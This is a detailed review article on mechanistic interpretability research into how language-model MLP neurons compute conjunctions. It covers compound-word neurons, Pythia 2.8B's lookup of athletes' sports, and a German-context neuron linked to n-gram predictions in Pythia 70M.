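A probe can identify a compound even if the layer doesn't compute the AND. Suppose one neuron outputs 1 when the previous word is "social" and another outputs 1 when the current word is "security". If a 2-sparse probe adds their outputs and sets its cutoff at 1.5, the probe itself performs the AND. Gurnee and colleagues describe the same problem for a probe that seems to find a "red triangle" feature in a model that represents only "red" and "triangle".

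A single neuron can also score well without computing an AND. In the first section's table, the neuron with the weaker bias outputs 1.5 for both words and 0.5 for either word alone. It computes an OR, but a probe with a cutoff of 1 would classify every example correctly. The non-linear excess, which Gurnee and colleagues didn't measure, would help to distinguish an AND from an OR. For this neuron, it is 1.5 − 0.5 − 0.5 + 0 = 0.5, half the value for an exact AND with the same weights.

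Finding a feature with a probe also doesn't establish that the model uses it. The usual test is ablation, in which researchers fix a neuron's activation at 0 or at its average and observe how the predictions change. Gurnee and colleagues report no ablation of the compound neurons, but they did ablate neurons that respond to a whole context, such as French text. Ablating one French neuron raised the loss on French text by 8 per cent in the smallest model but by only 0.2 per cent in the largest. Ablating single neurons that respond to facts about people, such as their occupation, had very little effect.

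For "social security", a fair test would be to ablate the three neurons together at "security" and compare the change in next-token probabilities with the change from the same ablation in "national security". Even a null result would be hard to interpret, because dozens of other neurons also carry information about the compound.

### Neurons or learned features

If several neurons jointly represent each compound, a list of neurons is an inconvenient way to describe what a layer computes, and learned features may work better. Two studies from 2026 give reasons to return to neurons, but most of their evidence comes from tasks other than recognizing word pairs.

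Arora and colleagues looked for circuits, small sets of units that can reproduce a behaviour while every other unit stays at its average activation. Their main task was subject-verb agreement, such as choosing "are" after "The parents". In Llama 3.1 8B, which has about 459,000 MLP neurons, about 200 neurons almost fully reproduced the model's preference. Earlier comparisons had favoured sparse autoencoders partly because they compared them with the entries of the MLP's output vector instead of with neurons. Circuits made of neurons were about 100 times smaller than circuits made of those entries. A better method for estimating each unit's effect closed the remaining gap between neurons and sparse autoencoders.

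However, the neurons in a sparse circuit can each have several functions. The three shared neurons in the invented example would form a very small circuit for "social security". Both findings can be true of the same layer, because Arora and colleagues measured how many neurons matter on a given input, while Gurnee and colleagues studied how many different inputs activate a given neuron.

Arora and colleagues' second case is closer to a conjunction. To name the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model has to combine "Texas" with "capital". They found a group of neurons for each and changed their activations. Suppressing the Texas group made the model name capitals of other states, and changing a single "say a capital" neuron made it answer with the state instead of the capital in most of their 50 examples. These interventions show that the model uses the neurons, which the compound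 study did not show. They identify the two inputs to the AND, but not the neurons that combine them.

In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) studied a different kind of learned feature, the transcoder feature. A transcoder is a separate network trained to reproduce an MLP layer's output from its input. It usually has many more hidden units than the layer, but only a few are active on any token. Each hidden unit is a feature that reads one direction from the input and adds another to the output.

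They compared these directions with those of the layer's own neurons in 13 public transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models. They counted a feature as a "neuron feature" if both of its directions matched those of the same neuron with a cosine similarity above 0.6 or 0.7. Two thirds of the way through Gemma 3 27B, 37 per cent of transcoder features were neuron features, and they accounted for 83 per cent of all feature activations. When the researchers retrained a transcoder for one layer of Gemma 3 4B from a different random start, most of the features that reappeared were also neuron features.

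The match is weaker in early layers, where models are most likely to combine neighbouring words. In one Gemma 3 4B transcoder, neuron features make up 22 per cent of active features in the first half of the network and 53 per cent in the second. Shabalin and Piotrowski note that this fits the 2023 account of early layers.

They also tested word pairs directly, extending the 2023 method to 1,500 pairs and the first six layers. They report AUC, the probability that a probe gives a random positive example a higher score than a random negative one. As a further check, they looked at the text that most strongly activates the best single unit for each pair. The AUC values below are for the first layer, and the last column uses the best unit from any of the six.

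| Model and unit | AUC, k = 1 | AUC, k = 8 | Strongest example contains the pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B, neurons | 0.891 | 0.991 | 0.0% |
| Gemma 3 4B, transcoder features | 0.988 | 0.996 | 75.6% |
| Qwen 3 4B, neurons | 0.946 | 0.995 | 0.6% |
| Qwen 3 4B, transcoder features | 0.992 | 0.999 | 21.7% |

A neuron shared among many pairs would rarely pass the check that gave 0.0 per cent. If a neuron detected 100 pairs equally well, its strongest example would contain any given pair only about 1 per cent of the time. The result is therefore good evidence against dedicated neurons for these pairs, but little evidence about groups of neurons. A shared code would explain the rise in AUC between one neuron and eight, but so would separate neurons for the two words.

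The transcoder's success doesn't show what the MLP computes either. A transcoder feature reads the layer's input, where both words are already present, and applies its own threshold, so it can compute the AND itself. The result also depends on the training method. For Qwen 3 4B, a simpler one gave a similar AUC, but only 2.6 per cent of the chosen features had the pair in their strongest example, compared with 21.7 per cent for the other method. Shabalin and Piotrowski are unsure how far the original model represents such features.

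For word pairs, the 2023 account still looks better supported than one neuron per compound, at least in dense models, which use every neuron in a layer on every token. Gemma 4 26B-A4B is a mixture-of-experts model, which splits most of each MLP layer into 128 small networks and runs only eight of them on a given token. Together, these networks have about 90,000 neurons per layer, compared with 10,240 in Gemma 3 4B. In Gemma 4 26B-A4B, the best neuron's strongest example contained the pair 20.1 per cent of the time. With that many neurons per layer, a model may be able to give more of the common pairs their own neuron.

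## How Pythia 2.8B maps athletes' names to sports

Gurnee and colleagues found neurons that respond to a word pair, but they didn't trace how a model gets from the pair to facts about it. In *Fact Finding*, published in December 2023, Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried to do this for one kind of fact, the sport that an athlete plays, in the 32-layer model Pythia 2.8B. They narrowed the lookup down to five MLP layers and ruled out the simplest explanation of how those layers work, but they did not find a complete explanation to replace it. They consider the ambitious version of the project mostly a failure.

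People's names are a good test case because they reuse the same tokens. Adam Smith, Adam Driver and Will Smith have little in common besides their names, so a model usually can't attach the facts about a person to a single token. There are also always more people to learn about, so the model benefits from sharing neurons among them, and names suit this sharing as well as compounds do.

### Reducing the model to five MLP layers

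Google DeepMind's team gave the model one completed example, "Fact: Tiger Woods plays the sport of golf", followed by an unfinished one such as "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of". The example used golf so that it wouldn't favour baseball, basketball or American football, the three sports in the test. From several thousand athletes in Wikidata, the team kept the 1,500 for whom the model gave the correct sport a probability above 50 per cent. This filter keeps some lucky guesses. If the model guessed at random for 1,000 athletes, it would be right about 333 times, but the 50 per cent threshold should remove many of those cases.

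The team then worked backwards from the answer by replacing one component's output at a time with its output for an athlete in a different sport and measuring the direct effect on the final logits. Only a few components had much effect, and the most important was head 20 in layer 16. This head mostly reads the vector at the last token of the name, so that vector must already contain the sport. A head is a linear map when its attention is fixed, so the team multiplied the head's matrix by the output directions for the three sports to get a linear readout with one score per sport.

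With this readout in place, they could remove most of the model. They "removed" a component by replacing its output with its average.

| What remains of the model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Everything | 100% |
| Linear readout in place of layer 16 and above | 98% |
| Also no text before the name and no attention from layer 2 on, read after layer 15 | 94% |
| The same, read after layer 6 | 85% |
| The same, without MLP layer 1 | 81% |
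| Two-token names only, with fixed attention in layers 0 and 1 | 86% |

The full model scores 100 per cent because the team kept only athletes it got right. The last row covers a different set of names, so it isn't directly comparable with the row above it. It describes what the team calls the effective model, whose input for "Michael Jordan" is

h = E_first(Michael) + E_last(Jordan) + constant

E_last is the surname's embedding plus the output of MLP layer 0, which in Pythia depends only on the current token. E_first is what the attention heads in layers 0 and 1 copy from the first name. E_last and E_first occupy separate parts of the space. MLP layers 2 to 6, with about 10,000 neurons each, then update h, and the readout turns the result into three scores.

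Because h is a sum of one vector per name, the four-name proof applies to any linear readout of it. A probe that the team trained on h for some athletes and tested on others was right about 50 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent for guessing. Some names evidently contain some information about the sport, perhaps because one of their tokens belongs to a single famous athlete, but the five MLP layers have to supply the rest.

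Some athletes don't require an AND. If only one athlete in the set is called Jordan, the surname is enough to get the sport right. The team argues that the last token doesn't determine the sport for most athletes, and found that removing the attention in layer 0 or layer 1 drastically reduced accuracy. This suggests that the first name matters, but removing a whole attention layer also disrupts much else.

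### Two hypotheses

The first hypothesis, single-step detokenization, extends the AND gate to neurons that each respond to many people's names. Detokenization means merging tokens back into a unit with its own meaning. Google DeepMind's example is the (Michael OR Tim) AND (Jordan OR Duncan) neuron from the first section, which adds facts about both Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan to the residual stream when either name appears. But each athlete activates a different set of neurons. As in the "social security" example, the neurons' outputs add up to a strong signal for the right person's facts, while the facts about other people differ from neuron to neuron and mostly cancel out.

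Every neuron in this account reads the raw names and writes directly to the answer, so a single wide layer could do the work of all five. The hypothesis makes three predictions:

- Layers 2 to 6 work in parallel and don't use each other's results.
- The same neurons matter for every fact about a person.
- The neurons that feed the sport readout compute the AND themselves.

Under the second hypothesis, hash and lookup, the early layers convert the two-name sum into a code nearly at right angles to the code of every other name, even one that shares a token. Later layers then map these codes to facts. The hypothesis is named after hash functions, which turn an input into something that looks random.

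Giving each full name its own random code would let a neuron distinguish Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan from the swapped names, Michael Duncan and Tim Jordan. A basketball neuron could have input weights equal to the sum of the vectors for the two players. If each player's vector is just a first-name unit vector plus a last-name unit vector, and all four of these are at right angles, the neuron's weighted sum is 2 for both players and both swapped names, so no bias can separate them. If each full name is instead represented by a random vector of length 1 in 2,560 dimensions, the width of Pythia 2.8B's residual stream, the weighted sum is about 1 for each player and typically within 0.03 of zero for the swapped names. A bias of −0.5 then separates the players from the swapped names.

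Hashing requires no information about which people exist, and even an untrained MLP should do some of it. The early layers should therefore process famous and invented names in the same way, and the sport should not be readable until the lookup begins. Different neurons could also look up different facts. For example, one neuron might respond to the codes of all basketball players and another to those of everyone who played for a Chicago team.

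The team stated both hypotheses in a deliberately strong form, to get clear predictions, and didn't expect either to be exactly true.

### Testing single-step detokenization

To see whether the layers work in parallel, the team replaced the signal from one MLP layer to another with its average, while leaving the earlier layer's effect on later attention heads intact. Performance dropped significantly, especially when the signal came from layer 2. The later layers therefore depend on the earlier ones, but perhaps not for computing an AND. For instance, if layer 2 always doubled the surname's vector, layer 3 would be adapted to the doubled vector and would do worse without it.

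The second experiment used nine facts about Michael Jordan that the model can produce. At the token "Jordan", the team replaced one neuron at a time in layers 2 to 6 with its average over all the athletes and measured the change in the log probability of each correct answer. If the same neurons supplied all nine facts, a neuron that mattered for one should matter for the others. The correlations between the effects on different facts were very low, except for a moderate one between the year of his NBA draft (1984) and the year of an Olympics (1992), possibly because both answers are years. This is direct evidence against neurons that output everything about a person, although it comes from a single athlete, and later neurons may compensate when one is replaced.

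Testing the third prediction requires measuring how much of the AND a neuron computes itself. The team used the non-linear excess from the first section, which they credit to then-unpublished work by Lovis Heindrich and Lucia Quirke. They calculated it before and after each neuron's GELU to distinguish an AND the neuron computes from one it copies. The invented neuron below partly computes the AND and partly copies it. Here Keith stands for all other first names and Smith for all other surnames, and a ReLU replaces the GELU to keep the numbers simple.

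| Name | Weighted sum with bias | Output after ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| Michael Jordan | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Keith Jordan | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Michael Smith | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Keith Smith | −0.5 | 0 |
| **Excess** | **2.0 − 0.5 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 0.5** | **2.0 − 0.5 − 0.5 + 0 = 1.0** |

The weighted sum already has an excess of 0.5, so earlier neurons must have computed part of the AND. This neuron's ReLU adds the other 0.5.

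For the real neurons, the team took the averages over about 10,000 combinations of about 100 first names and 100 surnames. They kept the neurons whose GELU increased the excess, multiplied each increase by the neuron's direct effect on head 20 in layer 16, and added up the results for each athlete. This total is the part of the sport's excess that reaches the readout directly from the neuron that created it. The median share was about 23 per cent of the excess, whereas it would be nearly all of it if detokenization happened in a single step.

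To calculate this figure, the team set negative values before the GELU to 0. Otherwise, some neurons that do nothing would seem to compute an AND. They have a negative excess before the GELU and outputs near 0 for every name, so their excess rises from, say, −1 to 0. The adjustment could also discard some real ANDs, because GELU outputs slightly negative numbers for some inputs and a model could use them. Attempts to allow for this didn't bring the share anywhere close to 100 per cent. The team still warns against relying too heavily on the measure, because it is complicated and involved many subjective choices.

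Together, the three experiments make the strong version of single-step detokenization very unlikely. A two-step version, in which neurons in layers 2 and 3 compute the ANDs and later neurons amplify them, would fit the results better. It would explain why the team found that the layers depend on each other and that the direct share is low. The low correlations would still be evidence against it, unless separate neurons computed the AND for each fact.

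### Testing hash and lookup

If the early layers only hash, a probe for the sport should do no better after layers 2, 3 and 4 than before them. Probes trained on 80 per cent of the names were tested on the other 20 per cent, over ten random splits. A probe can't memorize the sports of athletes outside its training set, so it scores well only if the model represents the sport in a consistent direction. Accuracy rose fairly smoothly from layer to layer, which rules out pure hashing. It rose more between layers 4 and 5, which suggests that some of the lookup is concentrated there.

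The early layers also distinguish known names from unknown ones. The team paired every single-token first name in the dataset with every single-token surname, then compared the real athletes' names with the other pairs. The MLP outputs were larger for the real athletes, even in layer 1, which isn't part of the effective model. Layer 1 seems instead to help later heads detect whether a name belongs to an athlete. This result also contradicts pure hashing, though it would be surprising if the early layers had learned nothing about common names during training.

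The evidence in favour of hashing comes from swapping surnames. If a layer's output f is additive in the two names, then

f(Michael Jordan) + f(Tim Duncan) = f(Michael Duncan) + f(Tim Jordan)

To measure how far a layer departs from this, the team took the distance between the midpoint of the two real players' outputs and the midpoint of the two swapped names' outputs. They then divided it by the same distance measured with unrelated unknown names in place of the swapped ones. The ratio is 0 if the layer is additive and close to 1 if the swapped names are no more similar to the real players than the unrelated names are.

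Three invented layers illustrate this. The first has a neuron for each of the four names, the second has an AND gate for each player, and the third has all six neurons from the first two. Unrelated names activate none of these neurons.

| Neurons in the layer | Distance to the swapped names | Distance to unrelated names | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| One for each name | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| One AND gate for each player | 0.71 | 0.71 | 1 |
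| Both kinds | 0.71 | 1.22 | 0.58 |

In Pythia, the ratio was typically 0.6 to 0.7 for the MLP outputs, and slightly lower in layer 2 than in layers 3 to 6. For the residual stream, which also keeps the original sum, it rose from about 0.3 after layer 2 to 0.5 after layer 6. Any nonlinear layer should break the additive structure to some extent, so the team repeated the test after shuffling the MLP weights and biases. The ratio for the shuffled layers was only 0.2 to 0.4, which suggests that training made the layers better at separating names that share a token.

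But the result doesn't distinguish hashing from detokenization, since the layer with two AND gates gets a perfect score without hashing. The result also didn't change significantly when the team started with unknown names, which is more useful for telling the two explanations apart. A hash should work on any name, whereas AND gates dedicated to real players would give a weaker effect on unknown ones.

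The team concluded that a partial version of hash and lookup may be right, in which the early layers mostly hash but also write some information about the sport. They admit that this version is extremely hard to disprove, because almost any gradual improvement across the five layers would be compatible with it.

### The baseball neuron

The clearest sign of a lookup was neuron 6045 in layer 5, which responds more strongly to a random baseball player than to a random athlete from another sport 89 per cent of the time. Its output reaches head 20 in layer 16, where it promotes "baseball" and suppresses "football".

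Replacing this neuron's activation with its average raises the loss on baseball players from 0.167 to 0.284, which is equivalent to the probability of "baseball" falling from about 85 to 75 per cent. Setting the activation to 0 raises the loss to 0.559, equivalent to a probability of 57 per cent. The neuron contributes substantially to the answer for many athletes, but the model can often give the right sport without it.

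The neuron partly amplifies what earlier layers have already computed. Its input weights have a cosine similarity of 0.46 with its own output weights and 0.22 with the direction that the head reads as baseball. Removing both of these directions from its input, along with the direction that separates baseball from the other sports, only lowered the ranking score from 88.7 to 83 per cent, so most of what the neuron uses lies in other directions.

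That remaining information could be a code for each individual player, as hash and lookup predicts, or an earlier "plays baseball" signal in some other direction. To try to tell which, the team removed everything in an athlete's vector that a combination of the other 1,500 or so athletes' vectors could reproduce. The neuron still ranked baseball players higher about 60 per cent of the time. Individual codes could explain this, but the team realised that a shared baseball direction could too. Every athlete's vector contains noise, so combinations of the others may not fully capture that direction, and some of it can survive the removal.

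In news articles, the neuron responded to baseball and sometimes to other sports such as cricket. On Wikipedia, it also responded to "External" in "External Links" and to "goal" in "football goalkeeping". A reader of Google DeepMind's post suggested that responding to "goal" makes sense for a neuron that suppresses American football, because a goalkeeper indicates soccer. Nobody seems to have tested this.

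Even so, the neuron fits the lookup step of hash and lookup much better than it fits single-step detokenization, because it handles one attribute for many people. A detokenizing neuron would supply many attributes for a particular group of people.

### Why the team stopped

Nanda and colleagues gave up on a neuron-level account after six to seven months of full-time work on the project. One problem was that they had only 1,500 facts from which to explain the behavior of about 50,000 neurons, so many different explanations could fit. The model surely also uses the same neurons for many other facts, and the athlete dataset can't show those uses.

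The Google DeepMind team also came to suspect that there is nothing more to find. Their fourth post calls a property that describes one example, such as "is Michael Jordan", a microfeature, and one that applies to many examples, such as "the first name is George", a macrofeature. A network that generalizes can use macrofeatures as intermediate steps, as an image classifier does with edges. In pure memorization, no macrofeature of the input helps with the answer, so the team argues that the intermediate steps need not mean anything to a human.

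Any neuron still has an exact description as a list of its outputs. A neuron that outputs 3 for LeBron James and 1 for Aaron Judge computes

3 · (is LeBron James) + 1 · (is Aaron Judge) + …

and the network adds up many such lists until the correct sport has the highest score for each athlete. According to the post, this is the only interpretation available for pure memorization, and it amounts to writing out the lookup table.

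The argument is convincing about the meaning of individual neurons but less so about the mechanism as a whole. Even if no neuron has a simple meaning, an explanation could describe how the network distributes names among its neurons and why the errors cancel. One possibility considered in the post is that each neuron is a weak, independent predictor of the sport and the network combines the predictions. The right hypothesis of this kind is hard to find because each one that fails has many similar variants that are harder to test. The 50 per cent probe score on the summed names also shows that mapping names to sports is not pure memorization.

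The team recommends treating the early MLP layers as a black box that produces a "multi-token embedding", a vector for the whole name from which later layers can read facts. In the athlete task, the text before the name made little difference to this vector. On general text, the team compared vectors computed from full passages with those computed from only the last few tokens. The two were similar in layer 0, with cosine similarities above 0.9 but often below 0.95, and became less similar with depth. Early layers therefore work mainly, but not exclusively, on nearby tokens.

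### Questions from readers

WCargo, a commenter on the first post by Nanda and colleagues, asked whether the five layers might repeat the same computation with different patterns of interference, so that their errors average out. Nanda replied that the layers depend on one another, since cutting the connections between them does damage. This makes the idea less likely but doesn't rule it out, given the team's caveat about fixed changes.

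Another commenter, Roger Dearnaley, proposed retraining layers 2 to 6 to change one athlete's sport and then checking which weights changed. Nanda objected that training can leave the old fact in place and add a stronger signal for the new sport in another layer, so the changed weights may not be where the original fact is stored. This is a serious problem for any attempt to locate a fact by editing it.

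A third, LawrenceC, noticed that the team mentioned but never showed its experiments on small networks that memorize random labels for pairs of integers. The researchers told him they had run several and left them out because the results were all negative. Readers therefore can't check one of the main reasons for thinking that the difficulty is general. A later section covers a small network that other researchers trained on famous names.

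Nanda later reviewed the project in the forum's retrospective on posts from 2023. He still trusted the circuit analysis, but considered the results fairly negative and preferred other approaches, such as transcoders. He also hadn't seen much work that built on the project.

### What later studies add

The broad outline holds in other models. *Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024) repeated the probing on Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B, and found that the sport becomes much easier to read between layer 2 and layer 7 or 8. But in these models, attention heads after layer 2 also affected the result. They might still be collecting the tokens of the name. If so, the clean division between copying and lookup would be partly specific to Pythia.

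For very famous athletes, a model may not need much of an AND. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) split the weights of GPT-2 Small into simple parts, each of which reads one direction and writes another. In the first MLP layer, one part was active on "obe", the second token of "Kobe", and another on "Bryant". Suppressing both reduced the probability of "basketball" more than suppressing either alone, so the two names seem to contribute basketball information separately. The four-name proof shows that this additive scheme can't work in general, but it works for a distinctive name. For Tiger Woods, the study found only a part for "Woods", presumably because "Tiger" alone usually isn't a name.

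*On the Representations of Entities in Auto-regressive Large Language Models* (2025) partly challenges the idea of a multi-token embedding. It tested whether a model can reproduce a full name from only the vector at the name's last token. This worked for at most 65 per cent of names, and worked better for frequent ones. So the last vector often lacks the complete name. It could still contain the sport, since a model can keep a fact about a person without keeping the spelling.

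*Inside the LLM Word Factory* (2026) describes two steps that resemble the start of the athlete circuit. Attention writes a signal that depends on the preceding word pieces, and an MLP combines it with the embedding of the current piece. The study had to use words that exist as single tokens, and split them artificially into pieces, to compare the result with the model's own vector for the whole word. Names like "Michael Jordan" have no single-token version, and it is still unknown whether the same mechanism applies to them.

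In *Stuffing MLPs Full of Facts*, Dugan, Garcia and colleagues (2025) construct MLPs that store a chosen set of facts, which avoids having to reverse-engineer a trained model. They say it is still unclear how trained models store facts. A construction shows that one particular set of weights can store the facts, and it can help establish how many parameters it takes to store arbitrary pairs, but Pythia's trained weights may be quite different.

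## A German-text neuron combined with word endings

The athlete circuit combines two neighbouring tokens, but one input to an AND can also be a property of the whole passage. "Information" is a word in both English and German, and "Informationen" is its German plural, so the ending "en" is a likely continuation only if the text is German. Lucia Quirke, Lovis Heindrich, Wes Gurnee and Neel Nanda report conjunctions of this kind in Pythia 70M, a six-layer model, in *Training Dynamics of Contextual N-Grams in Language Models*. They call an n-gram (a sequence of n tokens) contextual if neurons in late layers recognize and continue it only when an earlier neuron has detected German.

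### The neuron and the 189 trigrams

The German detector is neuron 669 in layer 3, the fourth of the six layers. A probe that uses only this neuron separates German from English with an F1 of 0.97 on European Parliament proceedings.

To test how the neuron affects the model's predictions, Quirke and colleagues fixed its activation at its average on English text, so that later layers received its usual English signal even when the passage was in German. The loss on German text (the average negative log probability of the correct next token) rose by more than 10 per cent.

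They then searched German text and kept a trigram if the model predicted its last token well with the neuron working, if the loss rose sharply without it, and if most of the rise came through later layers. To check that the effect came from the three tokens and not the rest of the sentence, they placed each trigram after 20 random tokens, drawn from the 100 most common in German, and tested it again. This left 189 trigrams. The first two tokens are the input to the conjunction, and the third is the one the model should predict.

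On these trigrams, holding the neuron fixed more than doubles the loss. Doubling a negative log probability squares the probability, so a prediction of 80 per cent would fall to 64 per cent or lower. The researchers say they chose n-grams for which the neuron matters, and they make no claim about n-grams in general.

### An AND or two added effects

A simpler possible explanation, without an AND, is that the German neuron raises the score of every common German token and the n-gram independently raises the score of its own completion. The first effect does exist. Quirke and colleagues multiplied the neuron's output vector by the model's final matrix and averaged the results separately for 188 frequent German tokens and 188 frequent English ones. The neuron strongly boosts the German tokens and has almost no direct effect on the English ones.

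Separating the two explanations takes four measurements, with and without German and with and without the n-gram. Let ℓ be the log-odds of the third token, log(p / (1 − p)). Effects that only add to that token's logit also add in its log-odds, so the interaction term has the same form as the non-linear excess:

interaction = ℓ(both) − ℓ(n-gram only) − ℓ(German only) + ℓ(neither)

In one invented model, German adds 2 to the log-odds and the n-gram adds 4. In another, the n-gram still adds 4, but German adds 2 only when the n-gram is present.

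| Model | Both | N-gram only | German only | Neither | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two added effects | 2 | 0 | −2 | −4 | 0 |
| German counts only with the n-gram | 2 | 0 | −4 | −4 | 2 |

In both models, removing German while keeping the n-gram lowers the probability from 88 to 50 per cent and makes the loss more than five times as large. A large rise in loss on the chosen trigrams can therefore occur without any interaction between German and the n-gram. The models differ only in how much German helps predict the same token after other words.

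The paper doesn't report that control. The nearest substitute is the effect on German text in general. Let T be the normal loss on the trigrams and G the normal loss on German text.

| | Neuron working | Neuron fixed at its English average | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 189 trigrams | T | more than 2T | more than T |
| German text in general | G | more than 1.1G | more than 0.1G |

If the increases are exactly 100 and 10 per cent, the interaction in loss is T − 0.1G, where T is the trigram loss and G is the general German loss. This is positive if T is more than a tenth of G, but the paper shows both only as curves. In relative terms, the neuron matters 2 / 1.1 = 1.8 times as much for the trigrams. This figure is rough because ordinary German text also contains many n-grams and the tokens to be predicted are different, and it is inflated because the researchers selected the trigrams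 for their large increases.

Their better evidence comes from separating the neuron's direct and indirect effects. To measure the direct effect, they ran the model normally and saved the outputs of all later layers. They then fixed the German neuron at its English average and put the saved outputs back, so that only the neuron's own contribution to the logits changed. To measure the indirect effect, they left the neuron alone but gave the model the later layers' outputs from a run in which the neuron was fixed. Both effects were large on German text in general, but the damage on the trigrams came from the indirect effect, so the direct boost to German tokens can't explain it.

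This does not prove that later neurons compute an AND. The selection already required the indirect effect to be larger than the direct one, and a later neuron that responds to German alone and boosts "en" after any word would also contribute to the indirect effect. The non-linear excess of the late neurons, before and after their GELU, would show whether they compute the AND, but the paper doesn't report it. It does say that contextual n-grams are not aligned with individual neurons, so each one is probably spread across several neurons, as with "social security". The results show that the predictions depend on the German neuron through later layers, and an AND is the most natural explanation.

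### The parts form before the link

The Pythia models are useful for studying training because EleutherAI published many intermediate checkpoints. The paper identifies these by number, without giving their training steps. *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026) lists the early ones as steps 0, 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, then 1,000. After that, Pythia has a checkpoint every 1,000 steps up to 143,000. The steps in the table are based on the assumption that the paper numbers all of these checkpoints, starting from 0.

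| Checkpoint | Probable step | What had formed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 512 | The model learns almost all the trigrams, and many German-text neurons appear |
| 13 | 3,000 | Neuron 669 reaches an F1 of 0.9 |
| 20 | 10,000 | Fixing the neuron raises the loss on German text by only 0.4 per cent |
| 30 | 20,000 | The neuron reaches an F1 of 0.97, but the trigrams hardly depend on it before this point |
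| 100 | 90,000 | Fixing the neuron raises the loss on German text by more than 10 per cent |

The model could therefore continue the trigrams long before it used the German neuron for them. It then relied on the neuron more and more over the rest of training, until holding the neuron's activation fixed more than doubled the loss on the trigrams. This early learning of n-grams is consistent with the many studies cited in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025), in which a model's predictions correlate highly with n-gram probabilities, especially early in training.

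The NeurIPS 2023 workshop abstract calls the result a hierarchical feature, and the full paper calls it a second-order circuit. Both terms refer to a circuit built from parts that were already useful on their own. Before the link formed, the German neuron boosted common German tokens, and the n-gram detectors boosted the completions of their n-grams.

At some point in training, 229 neurons, almost 2 per cent of the model's total, separated German from English with an F1 of at least 0.85. Neuron 669 was unusual in keeping this ability, which most of the others lost between checkpoints 10 and 15. For most of the 229, holding the neuron's activation fixed had no noticeable effect on the loss. The researchers don't know why the model learned so many detectors that it barely used.

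### A link that doesn't improve the predictions

The link made the model dependent on the German neuron, but the loss on the trigrams improved only marginally after checkpoint 10. Quirke and colleagues suspect that the link reduces interference. An n-gram detector that shares neurons with other detectors may partly activate on unrelated text, and requiring German would prevent many of these false activations.

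A toy neuron shows how this could work. Let x₁ and x₂ stand for the first two tokens of the trigram and g for "the text is German", and give the neuron a weight w on g and a bias that grows with it:

ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + w·g − 1 − w)

The last column is for English text in which one of the two tokens is present and interference adds 0.3.

| w | N-gram in German text | Same, with the German input removed | English text with interference |
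|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.3 |
| 0.25 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Training can increase w gradually from 0 to 1 without changing the neuron's output on the German n-gram. As w increases, removing the German input does more damage. At w = 1, the neuron is the three-input AND gate from the first section. Increasing w this way reproduces the main features of the training record, including the flat trigram loss.

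If this is what happens in Pythia, the benefit should appear in text that isn't German. An experimenter could test this by fixing neuron 669 at its German average while the model reads English and checking whether German endings become more likely in the wrong places. The paper reports only the opposite intervention.

### Evidence against sudden formation

Michaud and colleagues proposed in 2023 that a model's abilities consist of discrete pieces, each learned in a short phase transition. An ability that seems to improve gradually would then be a collection of pieces learned at different times. The German link doesn't fit this theory well because it forms slowly and doesn't coincide with a drop in loss. Quirke and colleagues suggest that circuits that reorganize a model internally may develop differently from circuits that directly improve its predictions, but they don't claim to have refuted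 the theory.

Their curves show averages, medians and ranges for the trigrams as a group. The group could show a gradual rise even if each trigram became dependent on the neuron suddenly, but at a different time. Plotting the 189 trigrams separately would test this.

How abrupt a change looks also depends on the time scale. If the step numbers above are right, the number of training steps grows about eightfold between checkpoints 8 and 11, where a change looks abrupt, and ninefold between checkpoints 20 and 100, where growth looks slow. On a logarithmic axis, the two would look about equally gradual. The order of events doesn't depend on the axis, so the finding that the parts came first is more secure than the contrast between sudden and gradual.

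Even the early jump may be weak evidence about circuits. The model learned English, German and the trigrams at about the same time, while Pythia's training procedure was raising the learning rate from zero. The researchers think this warm-up may partly explain the jump.

Other n-gram circuits do seem to form in steps. *Learning In-context n-grams with Transformers* (2025) studies a simplified two-layer transformer that has to estimate n-gram statistics from its own input. Solutions that use only shorter sequences are near-stationary points, where the gradient of the loss is close to zero, so training stalls at one before jumping to the next. Each jump improves the predictions in that task. The German link did not improve predictions on the trigrams, so there is no reason to expect the same pattern.

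Research on larger models supports the idea that models learn the parts of a computation before combining them. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) tracked a circuit through checkpoints of OLMo-2 1B, a model with about a billion parameters. The circuit handles prompts in which some labels occur twice and others once. The model could copy repeated labels at the earliest checkpoint, after 21 billion tokens of training. Between 315 and 839 billion tokens, it learned to withhold an answer for labels that occur only once. The study places the remaining step, which depends on the other two, last, and this model never mastered it. But this circuit relies on attention heads and isn't an example of an MLP computing an AND.

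A model's dependence on a circuit can also fall during training. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) tested OLMo-2 1B on a task where it must work out which of two people receives something. The circuit's necessity score was 50 to 70 per cent for most of training, then dropped to 9 to 13 per cent after a final phase on curated data. A German link measured at one checkpoint might likewise be stronger or weaker at another.

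### How far the result extends

The evidence comes from one language, one context neuron and one of the smallest Pythia models. The probe compared German only with English, so neuron 669 might also respond to related languages such as Dutch. Model size may matter even more, since ablating one French neuron in the compound study did far more damage in this model than in the largest one. A larger model might spread the language signal over many neurons, or it might not need that signal to continue n-grams.

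Later work has found more neurons that could supply the context. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024) describes neurons for text about particular regions, such as Canada or Japan, and many that are always active on text that isn't English. *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons* shows how to find such neurons in GPT-2 Small's first layer from the weights and one calibration text, even if they are inactive on that text. *Language Arithmetics* (Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues) identifies language-specific neurons for 21 languages in four models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. These neurons cluster in deeper layers, which leaves fewer layers after them to combine their signal with an n-gram.

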